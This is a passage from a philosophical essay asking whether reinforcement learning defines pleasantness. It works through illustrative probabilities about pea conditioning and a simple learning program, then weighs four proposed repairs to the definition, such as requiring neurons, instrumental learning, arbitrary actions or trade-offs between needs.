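The isolated cord is therefore a stronger counterexample to (a) than any organism without neurons, and the small program is a stronger counterexample to the other three readings. A critic who prefers a living example of (b) can use the cord or a decerebrate rat, depending on which of the two standards they find harder to satisfy.

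### An example with assumed probabilities

Some invented numbers show how much the uncertainty about learning costs the critic. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that peas can be conditioned and a 95% chance that they feel nothing. If the two are independent, the chance that peas are conditioned and feel nothing is

0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095, or 9.5%.

If reading (a) correctly defines felt valence, anything that can be conditioned feels something. This person thinks there is a 9.5% chance that peas can be conditioned but feel nothing, so they can be at most 90.5% confident in the definition, which is far from a refutation. Becoming certain that peas feel nothing would raise the 9.5% only to 10%.

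Suppose the same person is certain that the small program learns by reinforcement, and again 95% sure that it feels nothing. There is then a 95% chance that the program is a counterexample, so readings (b), (c) and (d) have at most a 5% chance of being correct definitions of felt valence. For someone only 80% sure that the program feels nothing, the chance that it is a counterexample would still be 80%, more than eight times the figure for the pea.

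The pea calculation may be wrong because learning and feeling may not be independent. The correct formula is

P(conditioned and unfeeling) = P(conditioned) × P(unfeeling, if conditioned).

The last term is how confident the person would be that peas feel nothing after discovering that peas can be conditioned. If the person considers learning a sign of feeling, the discovery should lower that confidence. Lowering it from 95% to 80% reduces the result from 9.5% to 8%.

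The two judgements may also rest on the same reason. Someone might doubt both that peas learn and that they feel because they think learning and feeling need neurons. A convincing demonstration that peas learn would show that learning doesn't need neurons, and might reasonably make that person less confident that feeling does.

The assumed numbers limit how much this can matter. Peas have only a 5% chance of feeling anything, so even if they could feel only if they can be conditioned, the chance that they are conditioned and unfeeling would still be 5%. That chance must therefore lie between 5% and 10%. Independence makes no difference for the program, because it certainly learns, and the person already took its learning into account in being 95% confident that it feels nothing.

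### What the failed replications change

The definition would be no safer if the pea result turned out to be false. Because the definition is a constitutive claim, it implies that a pea able to learn would have pleasant or unpleasant states, even if no pea has ever been conditioned. A critic who finds that implication absurd can object without waiting for an experiment. Likewise, a critic can ask whether a bacterium with the molecular circuit would feel anything, even if no bacterium has one.

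A defender might answer that being able to imagine an unfeeling learner does not make one possible. People could once imagine water that was not made of hydrogen and oxygen, but such water was never possible. If pleasantness and reinforcement are the same thing, as water and H2O are, an unfeeling learner may be impossible too. Even against this reply, the critic does not need the pea, because spinal cords and computer programs are actual learners and their learning is better established.

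A successful replication would make the pea a serious counterexample, but it would add little to the case of a critic who already accepts the program as one. In the example above, raising the chance that peas are conditioned from 10% to 90% would raise the chance that they are a counterexample from 9.5% to 85.5%, assuming independence.

The replications matter much more to a correlational claim, such as the claim that most species capable of being conditioned have feelings. If peas and ciliates can be conditioned and feel nothing, there may be many exceptions among plants and single-celled organisms. If the conditioning experiments continue to fail, those exceptions disappear. Neither an isolated spinal cord nor a program can replace the pea as an exception, because the claim covers only species of organisms.

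Replications also affect how hard it is to accept the definition's consequences. If peas cannot be conditioned, a defender who accepts that every learner feels can keep the definition without attributing feelings to garden plants. The defender would still have to attribute feelings to isolated spinal cords or programs, depending on how the definition is read.

### Four ways to repair the definition

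A defender of the definition could instead add a condition that excludes the unwelcome cases. Each added condition would need independent support, because excluding those cases is not in itself a reason to accept the new definition.

| The definition also requires | Main cases it excludes | Main cases left | Is there another reason for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Plants, single cells, circuits and programs | Isolated cords and decerebrate animals | Yes, but it concerns feeling in general |
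| Instrumental learning | Pea, *Stentor*, *Paramecium* with vibration and shock, molecular circuit | Program, decerebrate rats, perhaps isolated cords | Yes |
| Learning of arbitrary actions | All of the above except the program, on present evidence | Program | Yes |
| Trade-offs between needs | The program with one reward, and reflexes that ignore other needs | Larger programs, and possibly amoebae and slime moulds | Yes, but simple mechanisms may satisfy it |

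Requiring neurons excludes peas, ciliates and programs, but not an isolated spinal cord, which has neurons. The defender could then require a brain, though a decerebrate rat still has part of one. Requiring a cerebrum in every animal would exclude the rat, but it would also settle by definition that bees and octopuses have no pleasant states. Mason and Lavery avoid this by treating the cerebrum as necessary only in mammals and birds, which evolved to have one.

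The main reason for requiring neurons is that human experience depends on the brain. But this applies to seeing a colour as much as to enjoying a meal, so it does not explain what makes an experience pleasant. A defender of the definition would do better to use some theory of consciousness to determine which states an organism feels, and reinforcement to determine which of those states are pleasant. Learners that feel nothing could not refute that view, because it does not apply to them. A critic would need a felt state that reinforces behaviour without being pleasant, or a pleasant one that does not reinforce it. On this view, though, reinforcement alone would no longer explain felt valence.

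Requiring instrumental learning is less arbitrary, because the definition, like Thorndike's Law of Effect, was always about strengthening behaviour. This repair amounts to choosing reading (b) over (a). It excludes most of the disputed experiments on neuronless organisms, but nobody has shown that these organisms cannot learn from consequences. Mason and Lavery write that plants cannot, citing the failed pea replication, but that experiment tested only Pavlovian conditioning. The repair also leaves the decerebrate rat and the program as counterexamples.

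Requiring arbitrary actions gives reading (d) and goes further. Mason and Lavery report that one of the research groups that trains isolated spinal cords says there is no evidence the cords can learn such actions. Decerebrate rats failed to learn to climb onto a platform to escape from water, while rats that had lost only the cortex succeeded. Rolls's theory also provides a good independent reason for the requirement, since in it genes set an animal's goals and the animal finds the actions that reach them.

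Mason and Lavery suggest a human experiment that could provide further support. People would get a lever, a button and a switch, with almost no instructions. One device would produce a reward too faint to notice, another an equally faint punishment, and the third nothing. If people never came to prefer the rewarded device, that would fit the idea that learning new actions requires a felt reward. If they did, it would be some evidence that arbitrary actions can be learned without one. Neither result would exclude the program, which learns arbitrary actions by design.

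The stricter requirement may also exclude too much. Severe pain would still hurt a person whose brain damage had left them unable to learn any new action. A defender could say that pain is the kind of state that teaches new actions in people with undamaged brains, but that would define the unpleasantness of this person's pain by what pain does in other people. Any definition based on learning has this problem, and it gets worse as the definition requires more demanding kinds of learning.

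The last repair requires that an organism weigh a state against its other needs. Olds's rats did something like this when they crossed a painful grid to reach brain stimulation. Pleasantness might be what lets an animal compare such different things on one scale. This is a reason for the requirement, because an animal that could not compare hunger with danger would often make fatal choices.

But simple mechanisms can produce similar behaviour. When a chemical attracts an amoeba one way and an electric field draws it the other, the amoeba may simply follow the stronger influence. A slime mould that crosses a bitter bridge to reach food may also be responding to two opposing influences. Neither result shows that the organism puts both influences on a common scale. To test for a common scale, an experimenter would have to vary each need in small steps and check whether the organism consistently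 traded one off against the other across different actions.

A program could pass even this test by assigning one number to food and another to safety, then adding them before selecting an action. A defender who thinks that such a program feels nothing will have to identify something other than trade-offs that it lacks.
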